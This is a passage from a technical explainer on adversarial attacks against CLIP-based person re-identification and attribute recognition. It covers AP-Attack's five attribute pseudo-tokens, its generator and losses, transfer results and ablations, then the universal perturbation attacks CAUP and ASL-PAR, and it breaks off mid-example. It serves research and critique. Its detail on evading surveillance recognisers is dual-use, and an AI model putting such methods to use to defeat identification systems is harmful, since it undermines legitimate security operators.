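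The encoders come from *CLIP-ReID* (Li, Sun and Li, 2022), which adapts CLIP to re-identification by fine-tuning the image encoder and leaving the text encoder unchanged. Bian and colleagues used a version trained on DukeMTMC, a dataset of about 36,000 pictures of 1,404 people. The image vectors they inverted therefore came from an encoder already tuned to tell people apart.

For a batch of $N$ pictures, let $C(n)$ be the set of pictures that show the same person as picture $n$. The loss from image to text is

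$$\mathcal L_{i2t} = -\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c\in C(n)}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(v_n,\hat t_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(v_n,\hat t_j)/\tau)}$$

and the loss from text to image exchanges the roles of the two vectors:

$$\mathcal L_{t2i} = -\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c\in C(n)}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\hat t_n,v_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(\hat t_n,v_j)/\tau)}$$

Training minimises the sum $\mathcal L_I = \mathcal L_{i2t} + \mathcal L_{t2i}$. The constant τ plays the same role as $T$ in CLIP's classification formula. (The published versions of both formulas omit the minus sign, but without it training would push matching pairs apart.) The losses follow those of Yang and colleagues. If the batch contains four pictures of the same woman, each of her image vectors has four correct sentences, and the loss is lowest when those four share the probability equally and the sentences for other people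 get none.

Having several correct matches makes the description more consistent when the light or the camera angle changes. It may also make the networks less likely to record details that are visible from only some cameras. If a backpack is visible from behind but not from the front, a sentence that mentions it fits two of the woman's pictures better than the other two. That could be a problem for the fifth blank, which is for whatever the person is carrying.

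To check what the pseudo-tokens mean, Bian and colleagues looked for the real words closest to them. They had ChatGPT write a vocabulary of colours and descriptive words for each attribute. For each pseudo-token, they picked the two most similar words from its attribute's vocabulary and showed them in word clouds beside example pictures. The words described the people in the pictures correctly. This is reasonable evidence that the pseudo-tokens contain relevant information, but it comes from only a handful of examples, with no accuracy figure.

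### Does the fourth blank hold only the shoes?

The word clouds cannot be used to answer this question because the fourth pseudo-token could only match words from the shoe vocabulary. Even if it mostly described the coat, its closest match would still be a shoe word. If it encoded "black" from a black coat, the closest match might be "black shoes", which would look correct if the person also wore black shoes.

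The training loss does little to enforce separation either. It depends only on the vector for the whole sentence, so two sets of pseudo-tokens that give the same sentence vector have the same loss. If the fourth network learned to describe the entire person and the other four returned the same vectors for everybody, the sentence could still identify the right pictures. The result from Saito and colleagues suggests that one pseudo-token can hold enough information for this, although their photographs were much more varied than pictures of pedestrians.

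All five networks also receive the same input, and nothing directs the fourth to the bottom of the picture. If two pictures have the same image vector, they produce the same five pseudo-tokens, even if the people in them are wearing different shoes. This is in tension with Bian and colleagues' reason for attacking attributes, that an image's overall representation overemphasises its most distinctive features. Their pseudo-tokens can only divide up what that representation contains, so they cannot recover anything it has left out.

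Only the template encourages the network to put each attribute in its own blank. The text encoder learned from real captions in which the word before "shoes" usually describes shoes, so "red" in the fourth blank should move the sentence vector roughly towards red shoes. The strength of this effect depends on how well CLIP binds attributes to objects. Lo found that CLIP's text encoder often gives nearly the same vector to a caption and to a version with the attributes swapped, which suggests that the effect is weak. A network that put the coat's colour in the shoe blank might therefore be penalised only slightly. However, Koishigarina and colleagues could tell from CLIP's text vectors which colour belonged to which object in simple scenes, so the template may still help. Partial separation seems most likely, but that is a guess.

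Bian and colleagues also left out the kind of constraint that Baldrati and colleagues found necessary to make a pseudo-token behave like a word. Bian's pseudo-tokens only appear in one sentence, so they don't need to work in others. But if a pseudo-token lies far from all real words, there is less reason to expect "shoes" to restrict its meaning the way it would restrict that of "red".

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Textual Inversion Network for Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval*, build in more pressure to separate. Their sentence has one pseudo-token for the main subject and several for its attributes. The attribute pseudo-tokens come from vectors for patches of the image, which a small transformer combines in different ways for different attributes. An additional loss penalises overlap between the resulting features:

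$$\mathcal L_{ortho} = \|WW^\top - I\|_F^2$$

Each row of $W$ is one attribute feature. The off-diagonal entries of $WW^\top$ are the inner products of different features, and the loss pushes them towards zero. Lin and colleagues also replace either the subject or the description in a machine-written caption with the corresponding pseudo-tokens, and require the new caption's sentence vector to stay close to the original's.

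Even this does not guarantee separate meanings, because two vectors can be at right angles and both depend on the colour of the coat, just as $(c, 0)$ and $(0, c)$ both depend on $c$. The attributes also have no names, since the network learns on its own what each one captures. An attacker who wanted to change only the shoes would still have to find out which pseudo-token, if any, represented them.

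A simple first test for the pseudo-tokens of Bian and colleagues would be to merge the five vocabularies and see whether the words closest to the fourth pseudo-token are still about shoes. A better test would use attribute labels, which exist for two standard re-identification datasets, Market1501 and DukeMTMC-reID, according to Zhai, Zeng and colleagues (2024) in *Multi-Prompts Learning with Cross-Modal Alignment for Attribute-Based Person Re-identification*. For every pair of pseudo-token and attribute, one could train a linear probe and measure its accuracy on people not seen in training, which gives a five-by-five table if the labels cover all five attributes. If each pseudo-token mainly encodes its own attribute, accuracy should be high on the diagonal. The baseline for the other cells should be how well the true label for one attribute predicts another, rather than random guessing,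 because people in dark trousers, for example, often wear dark shoes.

Probes show what a pseudo-token contains, whereas editing the picture shows what makes it change. Let $x^{(j)}$ be picture $x$ with attribute $j$ replaced, for example with different shoes, and let $x'$ be a picture of somebody else. Then

$$R_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb E\,\|f_i(\mathcal V(x^{(j)}))-f_i(\mathcal V(x))\|}{\mathbb E\,\|f_i(\mathcal V(x'))-f_i(\mathcal V(x))\|}$$

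is the movement of pseudo-token $i$ after the edit, as a share of its usual difference between people. With perfect separation, new shoes would give a value near 1 for the fourth pseudo-token and near 0 for the others. If all five pseudo-tokens described the whole person, the five values would be about equal. The test would also need harmless edits as a control, such as a slight change to the pavement, because editing can leave traces that move the image vector by themselves.

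A third test would replace the fourth pseudo-token in the sentence with another person's and measure whether the sentence's similarity to descriptions of shoes changes more than its similarity to descriptions of coats. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, replacing one word vector at a time with a random one to map which regions of a generated picture depended on it. They did this because the layers of a text encoder mix the signals from different words, which makes the usual attention maps misleading. In their example, the map for the marker that opens the sentence was bright, while those for "puppy" and "hat" were dim.

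Fooling a re-identification system would not show whether the five pseudo-tokens represent separate attributes. The attack pushes each pseudo-token of the altered image away from the original, which might work quite well even if all five represented the whole person in overlapping ways. Separation matters much more to an attacker who wants to change one attribute and preserve the others.

### Fixed prompts, learned prompts and written descriptions

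The simplest alternative to inversion is a fixed sentence. This works when there is a list of possible answers. For example, the recogniser that Kong and colleagues attacked has one sentence for each attribute on its list. Re-identification has no such list, and "A photo of a person" gives the same text vector for everyone. Attacks built on class names have the same difficulty in re-identification, because every picture belongs to the same class.

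In *CLIP-ReID*, Li and colleagues instead learn the words. They give each person in the training set several learnable tokens, placed before the word "person", and adjust them during training until the sentence matches that person's pictures. The learned tokens are specific to each person, but the method doesn't assign one token to the coat and another to the shoes. Yang and colleagues also point out that people outside the training set have no tokens. An inversion network can produce a description from a picture of anyone, though the description may be poor if the person is unlike those in its training data.

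A third option is to have a model write the description in ordinary words. In *CLIP-SCGI*, Han, He and colleagues (2024) used LLaVA to caption pictures of people, then used the captions to guide training. Zhai and colleagues combined learned prompts with descriptions from ChatGPT and models that answer questions about images. Of all these methods, this one makes it easiest to check whether attributes are kept separate, because a person can ask about the shoes and the coat in separate questions and compare each answer with the picture.

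Written descriptions leave out a lot, however. In the fashion searches of Baldrati and colleagues, the target appeared in the top ten results 22.9% of the time with the network's pseudo-token, but only 14.0% of the time when a caption from a small captioning model replaced it. Searching with the text alone and ignoring the picture achieved 18.7%, so adding the caption made the results worse. Gal and colleagues found that even descriptions of up to 30 words, written by people who had seen the object, failed to capture its appearance. A current model would probably write better captions, but one such as "white trainers" would still describe many different pairs of shoes.

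For an attacker, pseudo-tokens have another advantage. A captioning model chooses its words one at a time, and a tiny change in the pixels usually leaves all of them the same, so the finished caption offers no gradient to follow. A pseudo-token changes smoothly with the picture, and the chain rule gives the effect of every pixel on it:

$$\frac{\partial S_i}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial v}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal V}{\partial x}$$

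The last factor is the same for all five pseudo-tokens. Changing the pixels can affect the shoe token only by changing the image vector, which the other four networks also receive.

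## How does attacking five attributes at once defeat person re-identification?

The five inversion networks let an attacker measure damage separately for each attribute. Bian and colleagues use them in Attribute-aware Prompt Attack (AP-Attack), an attack on re-id systems. They freeze the inversion networks and train a generator network to perturb pictures so that all five pseudo-tokens change. When a re-id system searches with a perturbed picture, it tends to rank other people above the right person.

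### Training the generator

PGD computes each perturbation from scratch, with repeated gradient steps. A generator $\mathcal G$ learns to output a perturbation for any picture in a single pass. The attacked picture is

$$x' = x + \mathcal G(x), \qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le 8/255$$

The generator's design comes from Mis-Ranking, an attack that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*. Once the generator is trained, the attacker no longer needs CLIP, the inversion networks or the surrogate. Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in their *Supplementary Material* that the generator takes 8.9 milliseconds per picture on a modest graphics card and 90.3 on a laptop processor, which is fast enough to alter video as it arrives.

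Each training step works as follows:

1. The generator perturbs a batch of pictures.
2. The frozen image encoder computes a vector $v$ for each clean picture and $v'$ for its attacked version.
3. The frozen inversion networks turn $v$ into the pseudo-tokens $S_1,\dots,S_5$ and $v'$ into $S'_1,\dots,S'_5$.
4. For each attribute $i$, the algorithm picks the clean pseudo-token in the batch that is least similar to $S_i$, written $S_i^n$.
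5. A triplet loss compares $S'_i$ with $S_i$ and $S_i^n$, and training adjusts the generator to reduce it.

The loss for one attribute is

$$\mathcal L_S^i = \max\big(0,\ \|S'_i - S_i^n\|_2 - \|S'_i - S_i\|_2 + \alpha\big)$$

where α is a margin. Re-id systems commonly train with a triplet loss that brings pictures of the same person together and moves different people apart. AP-Attack reverses the roles: it pushes the attacked token away from its own clean version and pulls it towards the least similar one.

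Suppose the picture shows a woman in white trainers, and the other shoe tokens in the batch are at distances of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6 from hers. The farthest belongs to a man in black boots, so his token becomes $S_4^n$. With a margin of 0.3, her shoe token might move like this during training (all the distances are invented):

| Point in training | Distance to the boots | Distance to her own trainers | Loss |
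|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation yet | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 − 0 + 0.3 = 1.9 |
| Partway | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Later | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 − 1.1 + 0.3 = −0.1, so 0 |

Each attribute's loss can't fall below zero, so once the shoe token is closer to the boots than to the trainers by the full margin, moving it further doesn't reduce the loss. Only attributes whose loss is still positive can lower the total, so training, unlike in a global attack, pushes the generator to disrupt several attributes.

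The algorithm can also choose a different person for each attribute. It might pull the woman's shoes towards the man's boots and her hairstyle towards somebody else's. The combination doesn't have to match anyone if the attacker only wants the search to fail.

A similar loss acts on the surrogate, which is itself a re-id network. If $m$ and $m'$ are its vectors for the clean and attacked pictures, and $m^n$ is the least similar vector in the batch, then

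$$\mathcal L_M = \max\big(0,\ \|m' - m^n\|_2 - \|m' - m\|_2 + \alpha\big)$$

and the generator minimises $\mathcal L = \mathcal L_M + \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathcal L_S^i$.

None of these losses uses the text encoder. It helped to train the inversion networks, but the attack measures distances between pseudo-tokens before they enter a sentence. A large movement of the shoe token therefore doesn't guarantee that the completed sentence would describe different shoes. For small changes,

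$$S'_i - S_i \approx J_i\,(v'-v), \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial v}$$

so the attribute losses amount to an attack on the image vector $v$ that gives more weight to some directions than to others. The matrix $J_i$ determines which directions count for attribute $i$. If two inversion networks have similar matrices, their tokens move together and the attack gains little from having both.

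### How well the attack transfers

Bian and colleagues trained the generator on DukeMTMC pictures. Its surrogate, also trained on DukeMTMC, was IDE, a simple re-id network that represents the whole picture with one vector. They then attacked eight re-id systems with other architectures. Some compare body parts separately, some use attention to pick out important regions, and two are vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches.

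The mean drop rate is the share of the victim models' average mAP (mean average precision) that the attack removes. The table gives it in percent for victims that differ from the surrogate in architecture, training dataset or both.

| Attack | Different architecture | Different dataset | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-Attack | 89.4 | 89.9 | 72.4 |
| PDCL-Attack | 70.8 | 88.3 | 49.5 |
| MUAP | 69.4 | 81.9 | 48.1 |
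| Mis-Ranking | 73.1 | 68.7 | 43.8 |
| MetaAttack | 24.6 | 93.5 | 22.3 |

The last column is the most realistic test, because an attacker rarely knows either the architecture or the training data of a surveillance system. In this test, AP-Attack reduced average mAP from 76.7% to 21.2%. The two vision transformers resisted the attack best. One of them, TransReID, fell from 86.6% to 38.0% mAP, while LSRO, an older convolutional network, fell from 77.2% to 11.1%.

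MetaAttack beats AP-Attack when only the dataset changes. It trains on several datasets, whereas AP-Attack uses one, so Bian and colleagues reasonably treat the small gap as a good result for their method. But MetaAttack collapses as soon as the architecture changes too. It seems to have learned how to fool one kind of network on any dataset. (MetaAttack normally also changes a picture's colours, a part that Bian and colleagues left out of the comparison.)

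PDCL-Attack, the runner-up in the last column, uses CLIP to guide a generator (Yang, Jeong and Yoon, 2024, *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*). Its creators designed it for image classification, with sentences that name each picture's class. Bian and colleagues adapted it to re-id, outside its intended task, by substituting the sentences that CLIP-ReID learns for individual people. The adapted version did hardly better than MUAP, which adds the same fixed pattern to every picture and uses no VLM (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2019, *Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack*).

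The paper's headline result is AP-Attack's 22.9-point lead over PDCL-Attack, but the comparison omits a stronger attack from largely the same research group. Bian, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced MTGA in *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* and tested it on the same eight victim models with the same perturbation budget. MTGA scored 88.2% when only the architecture differed and 69.6% when the dataset differed too. AP-Attack leads MTGA by 2.8 points in the hardest test.

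MTGA needs more models and data, training with three surrogate models and three datasets. It repeatedly checks whether a perturbation learned on one model and dataset works on another. Training takes 11.2 hours, compared with 5.2 for AP-Attack. But the older attacks also improve a great deal when trained on all three surrogates and datasets. In the hardest test by Bian and colleagues (2024), this raised Mis-Ranking from 43.8% to 59.1% and MUAP from 48.1% to 62.0%.

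### Victims of other kinds, and new pictures

Bian and colleagues also attacked a version of CLIP-ReID trained on Market1501. Its mAP fell from 89.6% to 32.7%, and the share of searches whose top result was the right person fell from 95.5% to 40.8%. The attacker's model and the target are both CLIP-type models here, but the target still only compares pictures with pictures.

The CLIP-based victim lost about 64% of its mAP, less than the two other systems in the same test. One trained without labels lost 87%, and one built for partly hidden people lost 89%. This is slightly surprising, because AP-Attack's image encoder is a CLIP-ReID model, although it was trained on a different dataset. The resemblance does appear to help the attack, since AP-Attack left this victim with 14.1 points less mAP than MTGA did, compared with an average difference of 2.1 points on the eight main victims.

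The five-part description assumes that clothes, shoes and hair are all visible, but objects sometimes hide part of a person. On a version of DukeMTMC where an object blocks part of every query picture, AP-Attack still reduced average mAP by 81.1%, compared with 72.2% for Mis-Ranking. Bian and colleagues explain that AP-Attack requires the attribute descriptions only to train its generator, which afterwards perturbs whatever is visible.

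The researchers also photographed 50 pedestrians and added the pictures to Market1501. The attack reduced mAP from 74.7% to 32.4%, a relative drop of 57%. This was clearly weaker than on the standard pictures, where BOT, the system in their example searches, lost 74%. The test was small, and the perturbation was digital, so a pedestrian could not wear it. An attacker would have to change the pixels between the camera and the re-id system.

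### How much of this is due to the attributes?

The best evidence comes from an ablation, in which researchers add the parts of a method one at a time. Bian and colleagues ran theirs in the hardest setting, where both the architecture and the dataset differ. Every version keeps the surrogate loss, and all the losses have the same triplet form.

| What the loss compares | Mean drop rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
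| Surrogate's vectors only | 40.3% | |
| Also CLIP's vector for the whole image | 63.6% | 23.3 points |
| Text vector for the whole sentence instead | 66.2% | 2.6 points |
| Five attribute pseudo-tokens instead | 72.4% | 6.2 points |

Using CLIP in any form accounts for 23.3 of the 32.1 points. Even the version with no text and no attributes beats PDCL-Attack by 14.1 points, so most of AP-Attack's lead over it must come from other differences, such as the form of the loss or the choice of encoder. Bian and colleagues instead say the lead comes from more thorough disruption of features and a more general sentence template.

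The final 6.2 points are the evidence for attacking attributes, but that step changes several things at once. The loss moves from the text encoder's output to its input. One comparison also becomes five, and because Bian and colleagues add the losses without weights, CLIP may simply have more influence over the generator. A good control would keep the five networks and five pseudo-tokens but use a template without attribute words, such as "a photo of a" followed by the five tokens and "person". If that also scored about 72%, the words "shoes" and "hairstyle" would contribute nothing.

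A second experiment varied the number of attributes in the loss:

| Attributes in the loss | Mean drop rate |
|---|---|
| Upper and lower clothing | 60.8% |
| Clothing and hairstyle | 62.0% |
| Clothing and shoes | 62.6% |
| Clothing and carried items | 63.1% |
| Clothing, hairstyle and shoes | 64.4% |
| Clothing, hairstyle and carried items | 67.2% |
| All five | 72.4% |

Attacking an attribute seems to help more when other attributes are attacked too. Adding shoes to an attack on clothing alone gains 1.8 points, but adding them when hairstyle and carried items are already included gains 5.2. This would make sense if a re-id system can rely on the attributes left intact, since attacking the shoes achieves little while the bag still identifies the person. This result is the most direct evidence for attacking several attributes at once, the idea behind AP-Attack.

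The same figures also show that attribute losses are not always better. With only the two clothing tokens, the attack did worse than with CLIP's single vector for the whole image (63.6%). With four attributes, leaving out carried items, it did worse than with the whole sentence (66.2%). An attack on a few attributes misses some of what the whole-image vector covers, and it needs nearly all five attributes to make up the difference.

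Scores also varied with the wording of the template. Bian and colleagues tried six templates, most of them variations written by ChatGPT, and scores ranged from 69.2% to 72.4%. The lowest-scoring template replaced "person" with a sixth pseudo-token, and they conclude that the word helps the networks learn human attributes. But another template kept "person", changed little except the phrase about carrying things, and scored only 69.6%. Differences of about three points, half the gain from using attributes instead of a whole sentence, may therefore have little to do with meaning. Bian and colleagues report no repeated training runs that would show how much of the variation is chance. They also chose the best template by its score in the same test that produced the 72.4%, which slightly inflates that figure. Even so, the weakest template beat the whole-sentence version by 3.0 points, so using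 attributes probably gives some advantage.

### A second re-id model in the attack

The CLIP encoder that added 23.3 points is CLIP-ReID, a version of CLIP trained for re-id on the same dataset as the surrogate. The attack's transfer may therefore not come from the general knowledge CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures.

Li and colleagues train CLIP-ReID's image encoder with three losses. The first trains it to identify which training person a picture shows, the second is the usual triplet loss that brings pictures of the same person together, and the third matches each picture with the sentence learned for that person. The first two are standard for re-id and need no text. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder with standard re-id losses alone already gave competitive results. The encoder in AP-Attack is therefore a capable re-id system by itself, and the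 attack has two surrogates, while most of the attacks it is compared with have one.

MTGA's ablation starts at 40.2%, almost the same baseline as AP-Attack's. Training with two more re-id networks and two more datasets raised MTGA to 64.5% without any VLM, while adding the CLIP-ReID encoder raised AP-Attack to 63.6%. The procedures differ, so the similar results could be a coincidence, but they suggest that much of the benefit may come from training the attack to fool a second, differently built re-id model, regardless of what that model learned from captions.

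Two replacements for the encoder would help settle this: the original CLIP, which has had no re-id training, and a vision transformer trained for re-id without CLIP. If the original CLIP gave nearly the same gain, the gain would be due to CLIP's general training. If the other transformer did, the largest step in the ablation would not depend on CLIP. The second replacement would work only for the version with the whole-image vector, because the inversion networks need an image encoder that shares an embedding space with a text encoder.

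The dependence on a single image vector may also limit the attack. Zhou, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue in *ALADIN* that re-id systems guided by CLIP capture fine attributes poorly because they rely on whole-image vectors and fixed sentences. Their system uses a multimodal language model to describe each attribute and CLIP to locate the description in the image. An attacker could likewise compute the shoe token from the region around the feet. The five tokens would then not have to share one source, which would make it easier to test whether separating them improves the attack.

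### Did the shoes change, or only the ranking?

A lower mAP shows that the system failed to find the right person, but not which attributes it got wrong. Bian and colleagues report no error rate for shoes, hair or any other attribute. Their evidence about individual attributes is again the word clouds, which change after the attack for most attributes. The attack trained the generator to move exactly these tokens, so the change confirms that training worked but is weak evidence about what a separate re-id system recognizes.

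The vocabulary behind the word clouds also leans heavily towards colour. Ten of the fourteen words for shoes are colours, and the list for upper clothing has only two pattern words, "checkered" and "solid". An attack that mainly altered perceived colours could produce a convincing set of changed words.

The attack's failures support the same conclusion. Bian and colleagues found that people in clothes with a distinctive texture were hard to hide. In one of their examples, the wrong matches wore a pattern similar to the query person's, but in a different colour. They conclude that the attack disrupts meaning and leaves texture alone. But pattern is as much an attribute of clothing as colour is, so a simpler reading is that the attack changes colour more easily than pattern. Comparing the drop rates for plain and patterned clothing would give an idea of how much the attack relies on colour.

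Bian and colleagues also argue from images of the perturbations. AP-Attack's perturbations cover more of the body than those from the version that uses CLIP's whole-image vector, and they roughly follow the person's outline. This is consistent with an attack on all five attributes, but MTGA's perturbations are also body-shaped, and MTGA has no attribute loss. MTGA encourages broad damage by randomly erasing patches of the perturbation during training, so that the generator cannot rely on one region. The body shape is therefore evidence that the damage is widespread, but only weak evidence that the attack treats the coat and the shoes separately.

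Better evidence should be fairly easy to get. One could run a separate attribute recogniser on the clean and attacked pictures, then use the attribute labels for DukeMTMC and Market1501 to count the new errors for each attribute. Training the generator on the shoe loss alone would be even more informative. If errors about shoes then rose far more than errors about coats, that would be some evidence that the fourth token represents shoes.

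### Beyond pedestrians

Bian and colleagues suggest that new templates could extend the method to faces, vehicles and other collections that contain only one kind of object, but they report no experiments on these. Vehicles would be a natural first test, since Li and colleagues also trained CLIP-ReID on two vehicle datasets.

For collections that mix different kinds of objects, Bian and colleagues propose using a multimodal model to write an attribute description of each object. Written descriptions provide no gradient, but an attack could still use the description of the clean image as a fixed reference and push the attacked image away from it.

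Attacks on re-id published in 2026 use other methods and do not retest the five-attribute loss. In *Adversarial AI through Frequency-Domain Imperceptible Attack on Person Re-Identification*, Sattar, Bukhari and colleagues alter image frequencies to which human vision is less sensitive. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) describes a generator of natural-looking patches that can also make one person pass for another, without retraining for each new target.

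The attack most similar to AP-Attack is *R^2TUA*, by Wang, Lu and colleagues, which targets systems that search for a person from a written description. *R^2TUA* gives a generator a picture and a false description, and trains it to make the system match the picture to the person described. The description can specify which attributes the attacked picture should appear to have, whereas AP-Attack uses the least similar clean token in the batch. Because the targeted system compares pictures with text, a successful attack also shows that the system has matched the picture to the wrong words.

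## Can one reusable pattern change attributes in many images?

AP-Attack's generator makes a new perturbation for every picture. A universal perturbation is simpler because the attacker computes one pixel pattern in advance and adds it to any picture. Adding the pattern takes almost no time and doesn't require the victim model's gradients, but the same pattern has to work on people with different attributes, such as red coats and blue coats.

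Two attacks use reusable patterns to change the attributes a model predicts. Shafiee and Elhamifar learned one pattern per attribute and combined the patterns to suit the class of the object in the image. Kong and colleagues trained a single pattern to change all the attributes predicted for a pedestrian at once.

### One pattern per attribute

Shafiee and Elhamifar attacked zero-shot classifiers, which use lists of attributes to recognise classes such as bird species, including classes with no training pictures. Similar species often differ in only a few attributes, and they argued that a single pattern for all species would miss these small differences. Their 2022 attack, compositional attribute-based universal perturbations (CAUP), builds a pattern $e_c$ for each class $c$ as a weighted sum:

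$$e_c=\sum_{a=1}^{A}\omega_a^c\,u_a$$

Here $u_a$ is the pattern for attribute $a$, such as "red wing", and $\omega_a^c$ is the weight of that attribute in an attack on class $c$. The weight is

$$\omega_a^c=\tanh\big(v_a^\top W_a z^c\big)$$

The vector $z^c$ describes the class with a score for each attribute. The vector $v_a$ represents the words "red wing" and comes from GloVe, a collection of word vectors learned from text alone. Training finds the matrix $W_a$, and the tanh function keeps the weight between −1 and 1. Because the formula needs only a description of the class, it also produces patterns for species that the attacker has no pictures of.

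Take two attributes and a picture with only three pixels. Suppose the "red wing" pattern changes the pixels by (4, −2, 0) and the "spotted belly" pattern changes them by (0, 2, −4). With invented values for $v_a^\top W_a z^c$, two species get these patterns:

| Species | Red wing | Spotted belly | Pattern for the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wings, plain belly | tanh(1.47) ≈ 0.9 | tanh(−0.55) ≈ −0.5 | (3.6, −2.8, 2.0) |
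| Brown wings, spotted belly | tanh(0.20) ≈ 0.2 | tanh(1.10) ≈ 0.8 | (0.8, 1.2, −3.2) |

The first pattern is 0.9 × (4, −2, 0) − 0.5 × (0, 2, −4). To choose between the two patterns, the attacker has to know the species in the picture or take it from the classifier's answer.

Training combines three losses. The ranking loss makes the classifier prefer a wrong class:

$$L_{rank}=\sum_{I}\max\Big(0,\ \delta+s_y(I+e_y)-\max_{c\neq y}s_c(I+e_y)\Big)$$

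Here, $s_c$ is the classifier's score for class $c$, $y$ is the correct class for image $I$, and δ is a margin. If δ is 1 and the correct species scores 5.0 while the highest-scoring wrong one scores 4.6, the loss is 1.4. The loss reaches zero once a wrong species outscores the correct one by at least 1.

The size loss, $\sum_a\|u_a\|_2^2$, keeps the patterns faint. (For attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, it penalises only values above a threshold.) The utility loss is

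$$L_{util}=\sum_{a}\tau_a^2,\qquad \tau_a=\sum_{c}|\omega_a^c|$$

where $\tau_a$, the utility of an attribute, is the total weight it gets across all classes. In the example, the utilities are 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 for red wings and 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 for spotted bellies, so the loss is 1.21 + 1.69 = 2.9. If the same total were split into 1.9 and 0.5, the loss would be 3.86. Shafiee and Elhamifar write that this loss ensures that every attribute has a utility above zero. It can't do so by itself, since it is lowest when every utility is zero, but it does discourage the attack from relying on a few attributes.

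On bird images, patterns trained with the ranking loss alone fooled one classifier, DAZLE, on 24% of pictures of species it had trained on and 18% of pictures of other species. Adding the size loss raised these rates to 53% and 40%, while adding the utility loss instead raised them to 90% and 82%. With all three losses, the rates reached 96% and 89%. Having a separate pattern for each attribute therefore achieved little until training spread the attack across the patterns.

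### Birds, animals and scenes

The fooling rate is the share of pictures that the classifier got right before the attack and gets wrong afterwards. Shafiee and Elhamifar compared CAUP with two attacks that use a single pattern for all classes: the original universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), and generative adversarial perturbation (GAP), in which a network learns to produce the pattern. They rescaled all patterns to the same size. In most tests, they measured size by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 6 spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels changes each value by about 4/255.

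The table gives DAZLE's fooling rates in percent, first for classes with training pictures and then for classes without them.

| Pictures | Size limit | UAP | GAP | CAUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | L2 norm 6 | 35 / 24 | 27 / 19 | 96 / 89 |
| Animals (AWA2) | L2 norm 6 | 9 / 15 | 11 / 16 | 89 / 76 |
| Scenes (SUN) | L2 norm 6 | 41 / 22 | 46 / 27 | 75 / 55 |
| Birds (CUB) | maximum norm 0.06 | 14 / 11 | 89 / 77 | 98 / 91 |
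| Animals (AWA2) | maximum norm 0.06 | 4 / 8 | 43 / 38 | 82 / 77 |
| Scenes (SUN) | maximum norm 0.06 | 21 / 10 | 90 / 78 | 85 / 71 |

CAUP's large lead on birds depends partly on how the pattern's size is measured. Under the L2 limit, CAUP beat GAP by about 70 points. Under the maximum norm, which most other attacks on VLMs use, the lead shrank to 9 points for classes with training pictures and 14 for the others. Under that norm, GAP did better than CAUP in four of the twelve comparisons (four classifiers on three datasets), three of them on scenes. Even under the L2 limit, UAP and GAP both beat CAUP on scenes against one classifier, CNZSL, which CAUP fooled only 22% and 12% of the time.

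Shafiee and Elhamifar give two reasons for the weaker results on scenes. Some attributes, such as "research" or "vacation", are abstract and have no definite place in the picture, unlike a red wing. The scene dataset also has only 16 training pictures per class, which may be too few to learn 102 patterns. The experiments don't separate these explanations, but abstract attributes don't always prevent the attack from working, because CAUP fooled another classifier, CEZSL, on 92% and 89% of scenes.

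The comparison is also uneven. CAUP is given the class of each picture and uses a pattern made for that class, whereas UAP and GAP each use one pattern for all pictures. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary universal pattern trained separately for each species, which Shafiee and Elhamifar did not test. But such a pattern couldn't be trained for species without training pictures, so the 89% on those birds is the best evidence that combining attributes is useful.

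All four attacked models match features from an image network with fixed attribute descriptions of each class, and DAZLE also uses word vectors for the attributes. Unlike CLIP-type models, these models use image features that weren't trained contrastively with captions, so CAUP's success on birds may not carry over to CLIP.

### Does the "red wing" pattern change the wing?

CAUP's formula ties each pattern only loosely to its attribute's name. Each attribute has its own matrix $W_a$, so $v_a^\top W_a$ can be any row of numbers, whatever the word vector $v_a$ is. Swapping the patterns for "red wing" and "spotted belly" and adjusting their matrices to match would give exactly the same class patterns and losses. Sharing one matrix across all attributes would tie the patterns to the words more closely.

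The trained patterns do look meaningful, though. Shafiee and Elhamifar found that patterns for different wing colours resembled each other more than they resembled patterns for bellies or backs. To attack pictures of the painted bunting, a songbird, CAUP gave the most weight to the purple forehead, purple crown and red breast, which are among the bird's most distinctive features. The errors also suggest that the patterns are meaningful. Many attacked pictures of grey catbirds, Arctic terns and Brandt's cormorants were misclassified as painted buntings, which Shafiee and Elhamifar attribute to the heavy use of the patterns for red wings and breasts.

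They never added the "red wing" pattern by itself and checked whether the classifier detected a red wing. In all their tests, an attack counted as successful if the predicted class changed, which could happen for many reasons. A classifier that must choose one species will pick another whenever the score of the right one drops far enough. An attribute recogniser can report any combination of attributes, or none, so its output shows more about what an attack has changed.

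### Moving labels within a body part

Kong and colleagues' attack, ASL-PAR, targets a recogniser of this kind called PromptPAR, which Wang, Jin and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Pedestrian Attribute Recognition via CLIP based Prompt Vision-Language Fusion*. CLIP's two encoders process the picture and the attribute sentences, a small transformer combines the results, and a final layer gives a probability for each attribute. Wang and colleagues kept the encoders and the transformer unchanged and trained only the final layer and some extra input vectors, several of which are specific to a region of the body.

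ASL-PAR first needs a set of wrong answers for each training picture. Kong and colleagues divide the attributes into six groups: gender, head, upper body, lower body, feet and hands. Within each group, they randomly move the labels of attributes that are present to attributes that are absent. Their example, where 1 means present and 0 absent, goes as follows:

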